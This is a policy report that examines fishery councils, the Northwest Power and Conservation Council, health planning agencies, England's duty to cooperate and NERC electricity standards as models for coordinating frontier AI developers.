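In 2022 the Mid-Atlantic council proposed lower commercial catches of summer flounder, scup and black sea bass, and the service adopted the proposal. Two fishermen, Raymond Lofstad and Gus Lovgren, sued. They argued that the council's members were federal officers whom nobody had properly appointed. In the Third Circuit's *Lofstad v. Raimondo* (2024), a federal appeals court agreed with them about part of the council's role. The statute let a council stop the Secretary from:

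- limiting who may fish in a fishery, if the limit was in a plan that the Secretary had written, unless a majority of the council agreed
- handing the management of certain fisheries to a state, unless three-quarters of the council agreed
- repealing a fishery plan, unless three-quarters of the council agreed

The court struck down all three vetoes under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution. Under this clause, a person who holds a continuing federal position and exercises "significant authority" is an officer of the United States. The president must nominate the most senior officers, called principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint the others.

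The Secretary had appointed 13 of the Mid-Atlantic council's 21 members, which might have been enough if they were inferior officers. The court concluded that the members were acting as principal officers, because nobody in the government could overrule a council's veto. Principal officers need Senate confirmation, and none of the members had it. The court removed the vetoes rather than throwing out the appointments, which left the members as employees who could keep their seats.

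The council kept the power to draft plans and regulations, which the court called its "most significant responsibility". The Secretary must still consult the council before changing its draft regulations, but the council cannot block a change by refusing to talk. If its members vote unanimously, the council can still require the Secretary to issue emergency regulations, but it cannot dictate their content. The service's regional director can prevent unanimity by voting no.

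The fishermen read the statute as letting the Secretary reject a plan only if it conflicted with a law, which would have made a lawful draft close to binding. The court held that the Secretary can reject a plan for any reason, partly because the fishermen's reading would have raised another constitutional problem. A council can draft rules because its drafts are legally only advice. Scacchi and Poon (2025), writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the fishermen in *Lofstad*, maintain that the councils still violate the Appointments Clause and democratic accountability. Judge Marjorie Rendell, who dissented, doubted that even the vetoes amounted to significant authority, since only the Secretary can issue regulations.

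Lofstad and Lovgren won their constitutional argument but did not get a larger catch. The rule they challenged stood because the council had not used its vetoes to make it.

Harris (2025), then acting Solicitor General, told Congress that the Justice Department would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, because councils rarely invoked the vetoes and losing them had limited practical significance. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) went further in a New England case, saying it would not defend the vetoes on limited access and repeal, though it would keep defending the core of the act.

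In 2026 the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits also held that the vetoes were unconstitutional, and both left the disputed catch limits in force. The First Circuit upheld the New England limits too, but according to the Eleventh Circuit, it held that fishers could not challenge vetoes that had not affected the rule they were suing over. William Pryor, the Eleventh Circuit's chief judge, added that courts can refuse to apply a statute but cannot erase it. The vetoes therefore remain in the U.S. Code until Congress repeals them.

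An American AI council with members chosen by governors or companies could probably draft safety rules for a cabinet secretary to accept or reject. It could not overrule the secretary unless the president nominated its members and the Senate confirmed them. Private bodies that write rules face a separate constitutional limit. An interstate compact can give a public body another legal basis.

### Alaska pollock

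Congress itself can limit who may fish, and it did so for Alaska pollock in the Bering Sea with the American Fisheries Act of 1998. Officials had capped the total catch and closed the season when the fleet reached the cap. Any fish that one ship left in the water could go to a rival, so each owner had a reason to buy a bigger ship and fish as fast as possible. The regional council could not end this race by giving each owner a quota, because Congress had temporarily banned new individual quotas in 1996.

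The 1998 act reserved the factory ships' share almost entirely for 20 vessels it listed by name. Nine others had to leave the fishery, and their owners received compensation from federal money and a loan that the remaining industry would repay. The act set aside part of the catch for villages on Alaska's coast and an allowance for pollock caught by accident. It gave half of the remainder to boats that deliver to plants on shore, 40 percent to the factory ships and the boats that supply them, and 10 percent to boats that deliver to floating processors.

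Before the 1999 season, the few companies that owned the factory ships formed a cooperative and divided their share by private contract. They then gained nothing by racing, because each company could catch its portion whenever it liked. They left some ships in port, fished over a much longer season and got more food out of each fish.

Congress also prevented shore-boat owners who refused to join a cooperative from blocking it or taking the fish reserved for its members. Once the owners of at least 80 percent of the boats that delivered to a plant had signed a cooperative contract, the government had to reserve a share of the catch for them, based on what they had caught in earlier years. The general rules that Congress wrote for limited-access programmes in 2006 did not change the 1998 act, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

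Federal officials, not the companies, set the total amount of pollock the fleet could catch, and the cooperatives only divided and used it. Ending the race to fish also did not protect people outside the cooperatives. In 2007 the fleet accidentally caught more than 100,000 Chinook salmon, a fish that many villages in western Alaska depend on. The council later proposed a cap on these catches, and the service adopted it.

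Frontier AI has about as few leading companies as the pollock factory-ship cooperative had members, so a contract among them might be just as easy to negotiate. But the pollock companies could slow down because each was sure of its share of the catch. Nobody can guarantee that an AI developer will keep its customers while it slows down, and new companies can enter the market without being on an approved list. An AI agreement would need some other way to protect companies that slow down from losing business to competitors.

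## The Northwest Power and Conservation Council

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council has more control over a federal agency than the fishery councils do. Its eight members write a plan for the electricity supply of Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington, and the agency must follow that plan when it makes large power purchases, unless Congress passes a law allowing an exception.

The agency is the Bonneville Power Administration, which sells electricity from federal dams on the Columbia River and its tributaries. Bonneville supplies a third of the electricity and owns more than three-quarters of the transmission lines in the region, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Federal energy council recommends big push to generate more power in the Northwest* (2026).

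The council exists because of an expensive forecasting mistake. According to its *Introduction to the Ninth Northwest Power Plan* (2026), the region's electricity use roughly doubled in the 1960s, and forecasters expected it to keep growing fast, so utilities planned a fleet of coal and nuclear plants, including five reactors in Washington state. By the late 1970s the forecasts were clearly wrong and the reactors were far over budget. Only one ever ran, and the project led to one of the largest bond defaults in American history. Salmon were also declining, partly because of the dams. In 1980 Congress passed the Northwest Power Act, which let the Bonneville Power Administration buy power from new sources on a large scale for the first time. The act also set up the council to guide what Bonneville bought.

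### Who writes the plan

Each of the four governors appoints two members, normally for three years. A plan passes with six votes, or with five if at least one comes from each state. The two members from a single state therefore cannot block a plan that the other six support.

The plan must forecast demand at least 20 years ahead, and the council must review it at least every five years. Congress's *Pacific Northwest Electric Power Planning and Conservation Act* (1980) also sets the order in which the council must prioritize cost-effective options. Conservation, which means using electricity more efficiently, comes first, followed by renewable energy, then plants that use waste heat or convert fuel very efficiently, and then everything else. Under the act, conservation can cost up to 10 percent more than an alternative and still count as no more expensive.

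The act, available on GovInfo, requires Bonneville to pay the council's expenses, up to a ceiling tied to how much power it expects to sell, and to provide the information the council requests, subject to trade secret law. These provisions make it harder for Bonneville to withhold money or data from the council when it dislikes a plan.

### The rule on large purchases

The act generally requires Bonneville's purchases to be consistent with the plan, "as determined by the Administrator", who heads Bonneville. Bonneville therefore judges its own compliance for most purchases. It can also buy a smaller resource that departs from the plan if it finds that the purchase fits the act's own priorities.

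A stricter procedure applies when Bonneville acquires a "major resource", which is a resource larger than 50 average megawatts acquired for more than five years. An average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously for a year. By the figures in The Herald's *Meeting needs for data centers, fair power rates* (2026), a typical 100-megawatt data centre uses about 70 average megawatts, so a contract of more than five years to supply just one such centre could cross the threshold.

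Suppose Bonneville wants to buy the output of a large gas plant for 20 years. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's copy of the statute sets out what happens next:

1. Bonneville publishes a notice and sends copies to the council, its customers and the governor of the state where the plant would stand.
2. At least 60 days later it holds public hearings, at which opponents can offer evidence and cross-examine witnesses as far as the hearing officer allows.
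3. It issues a written decision on whether the purchase is consistent with the plan. If it isn't, Bonneville can still find that it needs the power to meet its obligations.
4. The council then has 60 days to reach its own conclusion, by a majority of all its members.

If either Bonneville or the council finds the purchase inconsistent, Bonneville can go ahead only if it finds that it needs the plant to meet its obligations and if Congress passes an act that specifically authorises the spending. Even if the purchase is consistent, Bonneville must wait at least 90 days after notifying the public and listing the purchase in its budget.

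Five state appointees can therefore force a federal agency to seek an act of Congress. This is much stronger than a duty to explain, because the agency has to persuade Congress, which has many other things to do, and the plan prevails if Congress does nothing. The act separately imposes a duty to explain. When the council asks Bonneville to take some action under the plan, Bonneville must reply in writing, within 90 days if practicable, with either a way to do it or the legal reasons why it will not.

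The strict rule does not cover a contract for exactly five years or a plant just under the size limit. It also applies only to what Bonneville buys, so a private utility can build whatever its state regulators allow.

The rule has probably not changed many decisions. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed at the Supreme Court in December 1986, said the council had never used its power to block a purchase. By then Bonneville expected a surplus of power and had little reason to buy more. The council and Bonneville had also just agreed on which deals needed review, which should have prevented some disputes. Bonneville never became the main developer of new power plants, the role Congress had imagined for it, so the rule has applied to few large purchases. The rule may matter more after October 2028, when new contracts with customers could oblige Bonneville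 to find more power.

### A looser duty towards salmon

The council also writes a programme to protect the Columbia's fish and wildlife. It must start from the recommendations of government fish agencies and Native American tribes, and give written reasons for any it rejects. Bonneville must then spend money on fish in a way consistent with the programme.

The wording on dam operations is weaker. Helping salmon often means changing when and how water passes through a dam, which reduces the electricity it can generate. The agencies that run or regulate the dams must take the programme into account "at each relevant stage of decisionmaking processes to the fullest extent practicable". They must also treat fish equitably alongside the dams' other purposes. But an agency that has considered the programme does not need an act of Congress to reject part of it, and the council cannot vote to block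 that decision.

Courts can enforce even this duty to some extent. According to ELR's *National Wildlife Fed'n v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the commission, which licenses non-federal dams, had broken the act by failing to consider the council's programme when it issued seven preliminary permits for hydroelectric projects in the Salmon River basin. Such a ruling can require an agency to consider the programme properly, but the agency may well still reach the same decision.

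In 1987 the council adopted a goal of doubling the Columbia's yearly runs of adult salmon and steelhead trout from about 2.5 million fish to 5 million, and it later set 2025 as the deadline. Runs in the years before 2025 averaged roughly half the goal, and many of the fish came from hatcheries. This is a poor result by the council's own standard, but the loose duty is not the only cause, because ocean conditions and fishing also affect how many salmon return. Without the programme there might have been fewer. Since the 1990s, the Endangered Species Act has probably influenced how the dams operate more than the programme has, because it can prohibit actions by federal agencies.

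The programme has not settled the underlying conflict either. Environmental groups, the Yakama Nation and aluminium companies that bought Bonneville's power challenged amendments to it in *Northwest Resource Information Center, Inc. v. Northwest Power Planning Council*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1994. The court remarked that early optimism had largely given way to a classic struggle between environmental and energy interests.

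### Electricity that the region did not need

The council's record on conservation looks much better. Its draft plan of August 2026 puts the region's savings at more than 8,000 average megawatts, which makes conservation the second-largest source of energy in the Northwest after the dams. The draft sets a target of 1,060 average megawatts for 2027 to 2032, or about 175 a year. That is close to the average pace since 1980, so the council is asking the region to maintain its pace even though the cheapest improvements have presumably been made.

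It is hard to say how much of the 8,000 the council caused, because nobody can observe what the Northwest would have done without it. Appliances and buildings have become more efficient across the United States, and rising power prices would have encouraged some savings anyway. Several studies had found that conservation was cheaper than new plants before the council existed, and Congress gave it first priority in the act. But the council turned that general preference into numbers that Bonneville had to act on, and Bonneville and the utilities it supplies then paid for much of the work. The council probably deserves credit for a substantial part of the savings.

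The council's 1983 plan included model standards that limited the electricity needed to heat each square foot of a new home. The council could not impose these standards on builders, towns or states. It could only recommend that Bonneville add a surcharge of 10 to 50 percent to the power rates of places that failed to achieve similar savings. Representative Ed Markey had proposed an amendment requiring Bonneville to impose any surcharge the council recommended, but the House rejected it after another member argued that a state body could not constitutionally command a federal agency.

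The council recommended surcharges in 1983 and 1985, but Bonneville had not imposed any by the end of 1986. Instead, Bonneville studied homes built to the council's specifications and found that the energy targets were achievable, but that some of the suggested measures, particularly sealing houses against draughts, cost too much. The council then proposed revising the standards. The threat of a surcharge may have kept the parties talking, but Bonneville had better data on this subject and the power to make the final decision.

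### Influence through shared forecasts

The plan legally binds only Bonneville's purchases, but state regulators and utilities across the region use it as guidance. Washington's Energy Independence Act also requires utilities in the state to plan for conservation using methods consistent with the council's. State law therefore gives those methods legal force there without the council needing any power over the utilities.

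Its forecasts have a similar influence. When Washington's governor set up a group to advise on data centres, the group's preliminary report relied on the council's projection that data centres and chip factories could add 2,200 average megawatts of demand by 2030. Officials and companies that disagree about who should pay for new power lines can at least use the same demand estimate. The council also publishes forecasts well before its plans. It released a 20-year demand forecast in April 2025 (Northwest Power and Conservation Council, *Catch up on latest developments with the Council's next 20-year power plan*, 2025), 16 months before its draft plan.

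A shared forecast can also lead everyone into the same mistake, as happened in the 1970s. The council's recent experience is mixed. It adopted its previous plan in February 2022, then warned in a mid-term review that the plan would fall short if data centres grew as quickly as some expected. In *PNW data center boom could imperil power supply within 5 years*, Ramadan reported the council's warning that data centres might consume as much as 4,000 average megawatts by 2029. By August 2026 the council expected them to need about 4 gigawatts more by 2030, and Utility Dive reported that the council projected total electricity use in the region to rise by about 50 percent in six years. These estimates do not all measure the same thing, and nobody can judge their accuracy until it is clear whether the data centres have been built.

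The council now handles this uncertainty by publishing a range of possible futures. Its *Electricity Demand Forecast* breaks demand down by hour and by each of the 13 organisations that balance supply and demand on the region's grid. Planners can then identify purchases that make sense in most of these futures, and the council can revise its advice as it learns which one is occurring.

The draft also recommends an efficiency standard for new data centres. The council cannot make technology companies meet it, so they can ignore it unless a state writes it into law or a utility makes it a condition of connecting to the grid.

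A coordination body for frontier AI could publish forecasts of what models will be able to do and when, and agencies might plan around them in the same way. The body would need a right to information like the council's, but AI companies would resist sharing information far more than Bonneville, a public agency that sells a standard product and has little to hide from rivals. A trade secrets exception as broad as the one in the 1980 act could leave the forecasters with very little information.

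### The compact as a legal basis

Builders and door manufacturers sued over the home-heating standards and also challenged the council itself. The builders argued that the council exercised significant authority over a federal agency, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause did not allow governors to choose its members. Cavanagh pointed out at the time, in *The Regional Council in Court*, that no utility or public interest group had challenged the first plan.

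In *Seattle Master Builders Association v. Pacific Northwest Electric Power and Conservation Planning Council* (1986), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The council was an interstate compact agency, a body that states create by agreement with each other. Congress had consented to the agreement and set many of its terms, but the council's members owed their positions, pay and powers to state law. Because they did not serve under federal law, the Appointments Clause did not apply to them, however much influence they had over Bonneville. That reasoning distinguishes the council's vetoes from those that courts later struck down in the fishery cases.

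States that want to use this route need the three features the court looked for: a joint organisation, matching laws that depend on one another to take effect, and a commitment that no state can change or abandon on its own. If the agreement would increase the states' power in a way that might interfere with federal authority, Congress must also consent. It can do so in advance and attach conditions, as it did in 1980.

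The ruling is less secure than it sounds. Judge Robert Beezer, who dissented, thought the council was really a federal agency, because the states had made no irrevocable commitment and its only function was to oversee Bonneville. The federal government defended the heating standards on the narrower ground that they were merely recommendations. In its brief, the Justice Department said that letting state appointees overrule a federal officer raised "substantial constitutional questions", and that Congress had dictated most of the supposed agreement between the states. It urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, and the Court declined to hear it. The case did not involve the council's vetoes, so no court has had to decide what happens when the council blocks a purchase that Bonneville wants.

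Congress expected a court challenge. If a court strikes down the council or one of its main powers, the act requires the Secretary of Energy to re-create the council as a federal agency, with members drawn from the governors' nominees. Opponents would therefore gain little by winning. If three governors later asked the Secretary to close the federal council, Bonneville would need an act of Congress for every major generating plant whose power it wanted to buy. The fallback may not work as intended today, because a federal council with the same vetoes could face the problem that undid the fishery councils' vetoes.

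An AI compact would need several states to pass matching laws. It would also need Congress's agreement to constrain a federal agency, for example by requiring the Defense Department to buy only models that fit a safety plan unless Congress approved an exception. The council was part of a bargain in 1980 in which Congress gave Bonneville a large new power to buy electricity. The Defense Department can already buy AI models, so the states would have less to offer in return for limiting what it buys.

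## Health planning agencies in the United States and the duty to cooperate in England

Two governments made coordination compulsory and later ended the requirement. In the 1970s Congress passed a law creating about 200 local agencies to plan hospitals and other health services, and it repealed the law in 1986. In England, a 2011 law required neighbouring councils to cooperate over where to build homes, and the government revoked that duty in March 2026. The American agencies had little money to offer hospitals and no final say over what hospitals built. The English duty carried a severe penalty, but only for councils that failed to discuss a problem properly. If councils discussed it and still disagreed, nobody was responsible for settling the disagreement.

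### Hospitals with their own capital

In the early 1970s Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, reimbursed hospitals for their costs, including interest and depreciation on new buildings. A hospital could add a wing its area did not need and pass much of the bill to taxpayers and private insurers. Congress responded with the *National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974*. According to *Representing Consumer Interests* (Marmor and Morone 2005, first published in 1980), the act led to 205 health systems agencies. The act's supporters wanted planning "with teeth" that would cut costs and give more attention to consumers.

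Each agency covered a region, usually part of a state, and was either a private non-profit corporation or a public body. Its governing board normally had 10 to 30 members. A majority had to be consumers, and the rest were doctors, hospital managers and other providers. The agency collected health data and wrote a long-term plan for the region and an annual plan with local goals and priorities, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's summary of the act in *Montgomery County, Md. v. Califano* (1978).

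Stiles and Johnson, in *Regulatory and Review Functions of Agencies Created by the Act*, described the agencies' reviews of projects as tools for carrying out these plans. The most important was certificate-of-need review. A hospital that wanted to add 60 beds or buy an expensive machine had to show the state that the area needed the project. The local agency compared the proposal with its plan and sent a recommendation to a state agency, which made the decision and could reject the recommendation.

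The local agencies had more direct power over some federal health grants. They could approve or reject proposed grants in their region, although the federal health secretary could overrule a rejection. These grants funded services such as community mental health centres, and a hospital could generally build a new wing without them.

Hospitals had their own boards, reserves and donors, and they could borrow against future income. A health systems agency had almost nothing to offer a hospital in return for dropping a project, whereas a transport planning body decides which projects can receive federal money. The agency could only advise the state to refuse permission. Like the hospitals, frontier AI developers have their own sources of capital, mostly investors and customers.

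### What the permits achieved

The state's refusal was binding, so the programme as a whole was much stronger than its local agencies. New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964, and 23 states had programmes by 1974. The federal act pressured the rest to follow.

Researchers could therefore compare states with and without a law. In *The Impact of Certificate-of-Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, Salkever and Bice (1976) estimated how the early state programmes affected investment between 1968 and 1972. They found that the laws slowed the growth in beds but did not reduce total investment, because hospitals spent more on equipment and new services. State officials had concentrated on beds, so hospitals that were refused more beds could still spend the money on other things.

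Hellinger (2009) lists several other studies from this period that found little effect on either the supply of beds or the cost of care, and one that found fewer beds but no change in other investment. His 1976 paper found that hospitals increased their investment before a review law took effect. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against these laws, counts this as a benefit in its *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies* because patients gained access to more services in the short run. Hellinger saw the result as a failure. A law that announced a future review of large AI training runs could similarly encourage developers to start them early.

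Most of the early studies recorded only whether a state had a law, or for how long, so they averaged strict programmes with lax ones. States may also have passed laws because their hospitals were already expanding quickly, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

Hellinger's more favourable 2009 study used data from 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000. It found that certificate-of-need laws were associated with about 10 percent fewer hospital beds and, through that reduction, almost 2 percent less health spending, but it found no direct effect on spending. In the early 2000s, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, which paid for their workers' health care, also released internal studies that found lower costs in several states with these laws than in a handful without them. But comparing a few states cannot separate the effect of the laws from other differences between the states.

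However, several states repealed their laws without a surge in hospital spending, and later studies find, on average, slightly higher spending where the laws exist. The studies disagree widely, and it is still uncertain whether the laws raise or lower spending. Certificate-of-need review probably reduced the number of beds in some states, but there is little good evidence that it achieved its main purpose of cutting costs. A veto over beds did not stop hospitals from spending elsewhere, and a review of AI projects would have a similar gap if it covered only one input, such as the computing power used in training.

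### Consumers in the majority

Marmor and Morone explain why reserving a majority of board seats for consumers might have had little effect. They describe health politics as an imbalanced market, in which providers have a much larger stake in each decision than consumers do. A hospital manager's career could depend on a new wing, while stopping it might save each patient a few dollars a year. The manager would come to every meeting with figures and staff. A consumer member often had no organisation to report to and nobody to check the hospital's figures.

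Local interests in hospital growth seem to have weakened the reviews in most states. It is less clear that hospitals dominated the boards against the wishes of other members. A new wing brought jobs and shorter journeys for patients, and people outside the region paid much of the cost through taxes and insurance premiums. Many consumer members may therefore have wanted the hospital to expand, too. If so, a board with different members would have made similar recommendations, and the remedy would have been to change who paid for expansion.

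Defenders can fairly say that the agencies had too little time and money. Federal funding for health planning averaged about $130 million a year between 1976 and 1981. The local agencies did not receive all of it, but even the full amount would have given each little more than $600,000 a year. By comparison, Americans spent about $100 billion on hospital care in 1980. The agencies also had to recruit boards and write plans before they could review projects properly, and in 1982 Congress cut the funding to $58 million.

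More money would have bought better plans and more careful reviews, perhaps including reviews of equipment, but it would not have changed how Medicare paid hospitals. Congress began changing this in 1983, when it introduced fixed payments for most hospital stays, which weakened the case for keeping the planning agencies. The federal mandate for certificate-of-need programmes ended three years later, though many states kept their own programmes.

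### How England's duty worked

An English council writes a local plan that sets out how many homes its area needs and where they can be built. Some cities do not have enough land, and the spare land is usually in a neighbouring council's area, where residents may not want the city's houses. Regional strategies used to divide the homes between councils. The *Localism Act 2011* replaced those strategies with a duty to cooperate.

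The duty to cooperate required councils and certain public agencies "to engage constructively, actively and on an ongoing basis" when they prepared plans with significant effects on more than one area. It created no new body. Councils and agencies had to consider making joint agreements or joint plans, but no council had to accept homes that a neighbouring area needed.

An inspector appointed by the national government examined each plan. The inspector read the minutes of the councils' meetings and the letters between them, and judged whether the councils had seriously tried to deal with the shared problem. Inspectors looked for evidence that the councils had discussed actual numbers early enough to affect the plan, and did not accept a long list of meetings as sufficient.

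If a plan had the wrong number of homes, the act let the inspector recommend changes to fix it only if the council had complied with the duty to cooperate. Otherwise, the inspector had to recommend against adopting the plan. The duty applied to the preparation of a plan, which ended when the council submitted it for examination, so the council could not make up for a missed meeting after that. A council that failed the duty usually had to withdraw its plan and start again after years of work.

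### Two plans that failed

Sevenoaks is a district south-east of London where 93 percent of the land is Green Belt, which national policy protects from most building. Dove (2020), the High Court judge who heard its case, recounts in *SDC Local Plan High Court Judgement* that the government's formula put the district's need at 13,960 homes over 20 years. The council's plan provided for 10,568.

In February 2019 the council told a visiting inspector that it had not formally asked its neighbours to take the rest. It said that none of them was willing and that asking would sour relations. The inspector warned that any examiner would look closely at this. The council wrote to its neighbours on 11 April and submitted the plan 19 days later. According to the council's own note, a former inspector who ran a workshop for it that month advised that it had done all it could.

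The inspector who examined the plan disagreed. She accepted that the neighbours might have refused no matter when Sevenoaks asked, and that the duty did not require a solution. But she said an earlier refusal would have given Sevenoaks time to reconsider how much of its own land it could use. The council challenged her decision, arguing again that its neighbours would have refused. Estates Gazette reported that the judge found no substance in any of the council's grounds.

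Sevenoaks may have lost its plan over talks with neighbouring councils that would not have produced any homes. One neighbour, Tonbridge and Malling, was already taking about 160 hectares out of the Green Belt to meet its own housing needs and considered it unreasonable to meet Sevenoaks's as well. Inspectors later rejected Tonbridge and Malling's plan too, partly because it had not engaged properly with Sevenoaks about the same housing shortage.

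Oxford's boundary is tight and Green Belt surrounds it, so the city has long depended on its neighbours for housing land. Four of the five Oxfordshire district councils signed an agreement in 2016 on how to share out the homes that Oxford could not fit. South Oxfordshire did not sign, but later included its share of the homes in its plan. According to a letter from the Planning Inspectorate (2025), work on a joint plan for the whole county collapsed in August 2022, mainly because the councils could not agree on how to plan for future housing needs.

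Oxford then commissioned a new assessment with only one of its neighbours, Cherwell. The assessment put the city's need at 1,322 homes a year, compared with 762 under the government's formula. Oxford had room for 481 a year. Oxford City Council says it invited the other districts to join, but inspectors ruled in September 2024 that it had not met the duty to cooperate.

A year later inspectors reached the same conclusion about the joint plan of South Oxfordshire and the Vale of White Horse, two councils that had opposed Oxford's figures. The councils had attended many meetings with Oxford. But between January and November 2024 they mostly waited to see what would happen to Oxford's plan, and the inspectors found no meaningful discussion of the disputed homes outside the formal examination.

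County officials had already calculated in 2023 that sites set aside near Oxford could hold about 2,846 more homes, enough to cover the further 2,528 that Oxford was asking its neighbours to take. The minutes of a later meeting record that there were "politics that stop it being a commonly agreed note", and the councils took the work no further. Although they had the information they needed for a compromise, nobody could require them to accept one.

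### A duty to meet and a duty to agree

A duty to meet is easier to impose than a duty to agree, because it leaves each party free to refuse. In England, the duty to cooperate often produced records of meetings instead of decisions. The Planning Inspectorate's letter described much of the Oxfordshire engagement as "reactive and procedural". The council seeking approval for its plan also faced the penalty immediately, while a neighbour that had refused to help faced an inspector only when its own plan came up.

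A law that only required AI developers to discuss release dates or safety tests would probably have the same result. The companies could attend the meetings, record their disagreement and carry on as before. A backstop that applied when they failed to agree would give them more reason to compromise, but it would also give power to whoever wrote it.

England's severe penalty did not solve this problem, and it created another. Once inspectors found a failure, rejection of the council's plan was almost automatic, like the funding cutoff under the American air-quality rule, so councils had good reason to take the threat seriously. But rejecting a plan also delayed housing the government wanted. In October 2025 the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, asked inspectors to be flexible. Paul Morrison, the Planning Inspectorate's chief executive, replied that their "hands are tied" when a council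 has not engaged, according to Local Government Lawyer's *PINS chief says inspectors' "hands are tied" on duty to cooperate*.

### How many homes moved

The best case for the duty also comes from Oxfordshire. Oxford City Council's *Memorandum of Understanding on co-operating to meet Oxford's unmet housing need* (2026) records that Oxford's four neighbouring councils included 14,300 homes for the city in plans they adopted between 2018 and 2020. The agreement behind these plans was not purely voluntary, because the national government directed South Oxfordshire to finish its plan when the council's new leaders tried to withdraw it after the 2019 election.

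Builders have completed few of the homes on the sites meant for Oxford:

| Council | Homes promised for Oxford | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cherwell | 4,400 | None complete by March 2025 |
| South Oxfordshire | 4,950 | None complete on the three sites next to Oxford |
| Vale of White Horse | 2,200 | Can be anywhere in the district, so hard to count |
| West Oxfordshire | 2,750 | 237 complete at one site, none at the other |

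This is weak evidence against the agreement itself, because large sites are slow to build and a council cannot make a developer build. But including homes in a plan does not mean that people in Oxford will soon be able to live in them.

All five councils signed the new memorandum in July 2026, after the statutory duty to cooperate had ended in March. The neighbours' draft plans now provide 13,208 homes towards a need of 12,519 for 2025 to 2045. This is weak evidence that cooperation works without a statutory duty, because Oxford had asked for help, and the councils had reached an interim agreement, while the duty was still in force. South Oxfordshire and the Vale had also just failed the test, which gave them a strong reason to be more helpful. The councils had already promised most of the 13,208 homes under the 2016 agreement but had not yet seen them built.

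Elsewhere the results look worse. There seems to be no national count of homes that moved between areas because of the duty. Savills, a property company, found that councils next to England's 20 largest cities were planning for 56,400 homes a year but needed 61,000 for themselves. As a group they were therefore taking none of the cities' overspill, though individual councils may have taken some. Local Government Lawyer's *Council snubs request by city to co-operate on delivering housing need* reported that South Gloucestershire told Bristol it could not help, although Bristol had been seeking its cooperation since 2017. Armfield, a planning consultant, describes a "persistent shortfall" around Birmingham.

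The duty did produce better information. Councils commissioned joint studies of housing need, and the Oxfordshire authorities completed a shared assessment of sites for Gypsies and Travellers even while arguing about Oxford. Without the duty, some councils would probably have talked to their neighbours less. The Sevenoaks inspector thought earlier engagement would have been much more likely to lead to an effective strategy, but no one could test this.

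### The replacement

In *Local plan reforms*, Pennycook (2025) announced in November 2025 that the government would abolish the duty to cooperate. He wrote that it had led to "some notable local plan failures", partly because inspectors could not lawfully repair a failure during an examination. Morrison (2025) welcomed the decision for the same reason. The duty ended on 25 March 2026, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news 5 March 2026* (2026). The joint plan of South Oxfordshire and the Vale stayed in examination, and inspectors scheduled more hearings for July.

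National policy still tells councils to cooperate and to consider their neighbours' unmet needs. An inspector can now correct a plan that ignores this, for example by adding sites, instead of rejecting it. Smulian reports in *Chief Planner defends removal of duty to cooperate from new plan-making system* that critics feared weaker plans would be approved. The worry is reasonable, because a council that expects an inspector to fix its plan risks less by ignoring its neighbours.

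The larger change is a return to planning above the council level. Under the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025, new spatial development strategies will divide housing between the councils in an area, and local plans will generally have to conform to them. A council can still argue for a smaller share, but it can no longer keep its share at zero by refusing to agree. It is too early to tell whether the strategies will get more homes built, and the councils that refused their neighbours' requests may contest their new shares just as hard.

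## Industry standards bodies in electricity, nuclear power and brokerage

The health planning agencies tried to influence hospitals from outside, mostly by giving opinions. American power companies, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have industry bodies that write standards for their members or inspect them, often with help from people who have done the work. A federal regulator backs each body and can fine a company or stop it from operating.

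### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Power companies that share a grid depend on each other's maintenance. When one line fails, its electricity shifts to neighbouring lines, which can overload and fail. In November 1965 a failure of this kind cut off about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. In response, utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968. ENR's *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why* (2003) describes it as a voluntary association whose members agreed to follow common procedures, but NERC could not fine a member that ignored them.

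On 14 August 2003 an Ohio utility lost several lines that had sagged into overgrown trees. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators did not react in time, and a blackout spread to about 50 million people. NERC's president, Michehl Gent, told ENR that either somebody had broken the rules or the rules were wrong. A joint investigation by the American and Canadian governments found that companies had violated several NERC policies and that some policies were too vague to enforce.

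The investigators recommended mandatory standards with penalties, and Congress adopted them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005 (Hydro-Québec, *Reliability News No. 4*). *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) notes that draft bills had proposed a mandatory system run by the industry as early as 1998. The blackout added political pressure, but the standards still took two more years to become law, partly because they were in a large energy bill full of unrelated disputes.

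The new system could start fairly quickly because the industry had already written most of the rules. According to NERC's list of milestones, 90 measurable standards took effect in April 2005, four months before the act, but compliance was voluntary. NERC later submitted 107 standards to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2006) proposed to approve 83 of them. FERC approved the 83 in 2007 but required significant improvements to 56 of them. Compliance became compulsory that June, nearly four years after the blackout.

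Voluntary standards for the electric grid did not prevent the 2003 blackout, but they gave Congress a basis for mandatory ones. An AI body with no power to punish could be useful in the same way if its standards were specific enough for a regulator to enforce later.

### How the industry votes on its rules

A team of mostly industry engineers drafts each electricity standard and publishes it for comment. The U.S. Code requires NERC to balance the interests involved, which it does by sorting voters into ten groups, such as owners of power lines, owners of power plants, and large customers. A standard traditionally needs two-thirds support, averaged across the groups, so a group with 100 voters counts no more than a group with ten.

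Suppose only two groups vote. Ninety of 100 line owners support a draft, but only four of ten large customers do. About 85 percent of all voters support the draft, but the average of the two groups' support is 65 percent, which is too low to pass. Line owners therefore cannot outvote everyone else by turning up in greater numbers, but different kinds of power companies still dominate several of the ten groups.

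An approved draft then goes to FERC. Under the U.S. Code, FERC may approve a standard if it is fair and in the public interest, and must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. If FERC disapproves of any part, it must send the standard back to NERC for further work. The Code also lets FERC order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject, but FERC cannot write one itself. NERC therefore has more control over the wording of its standards than a fishery council has over its draft regulations, which the fisheries service can alter after consulting the council.

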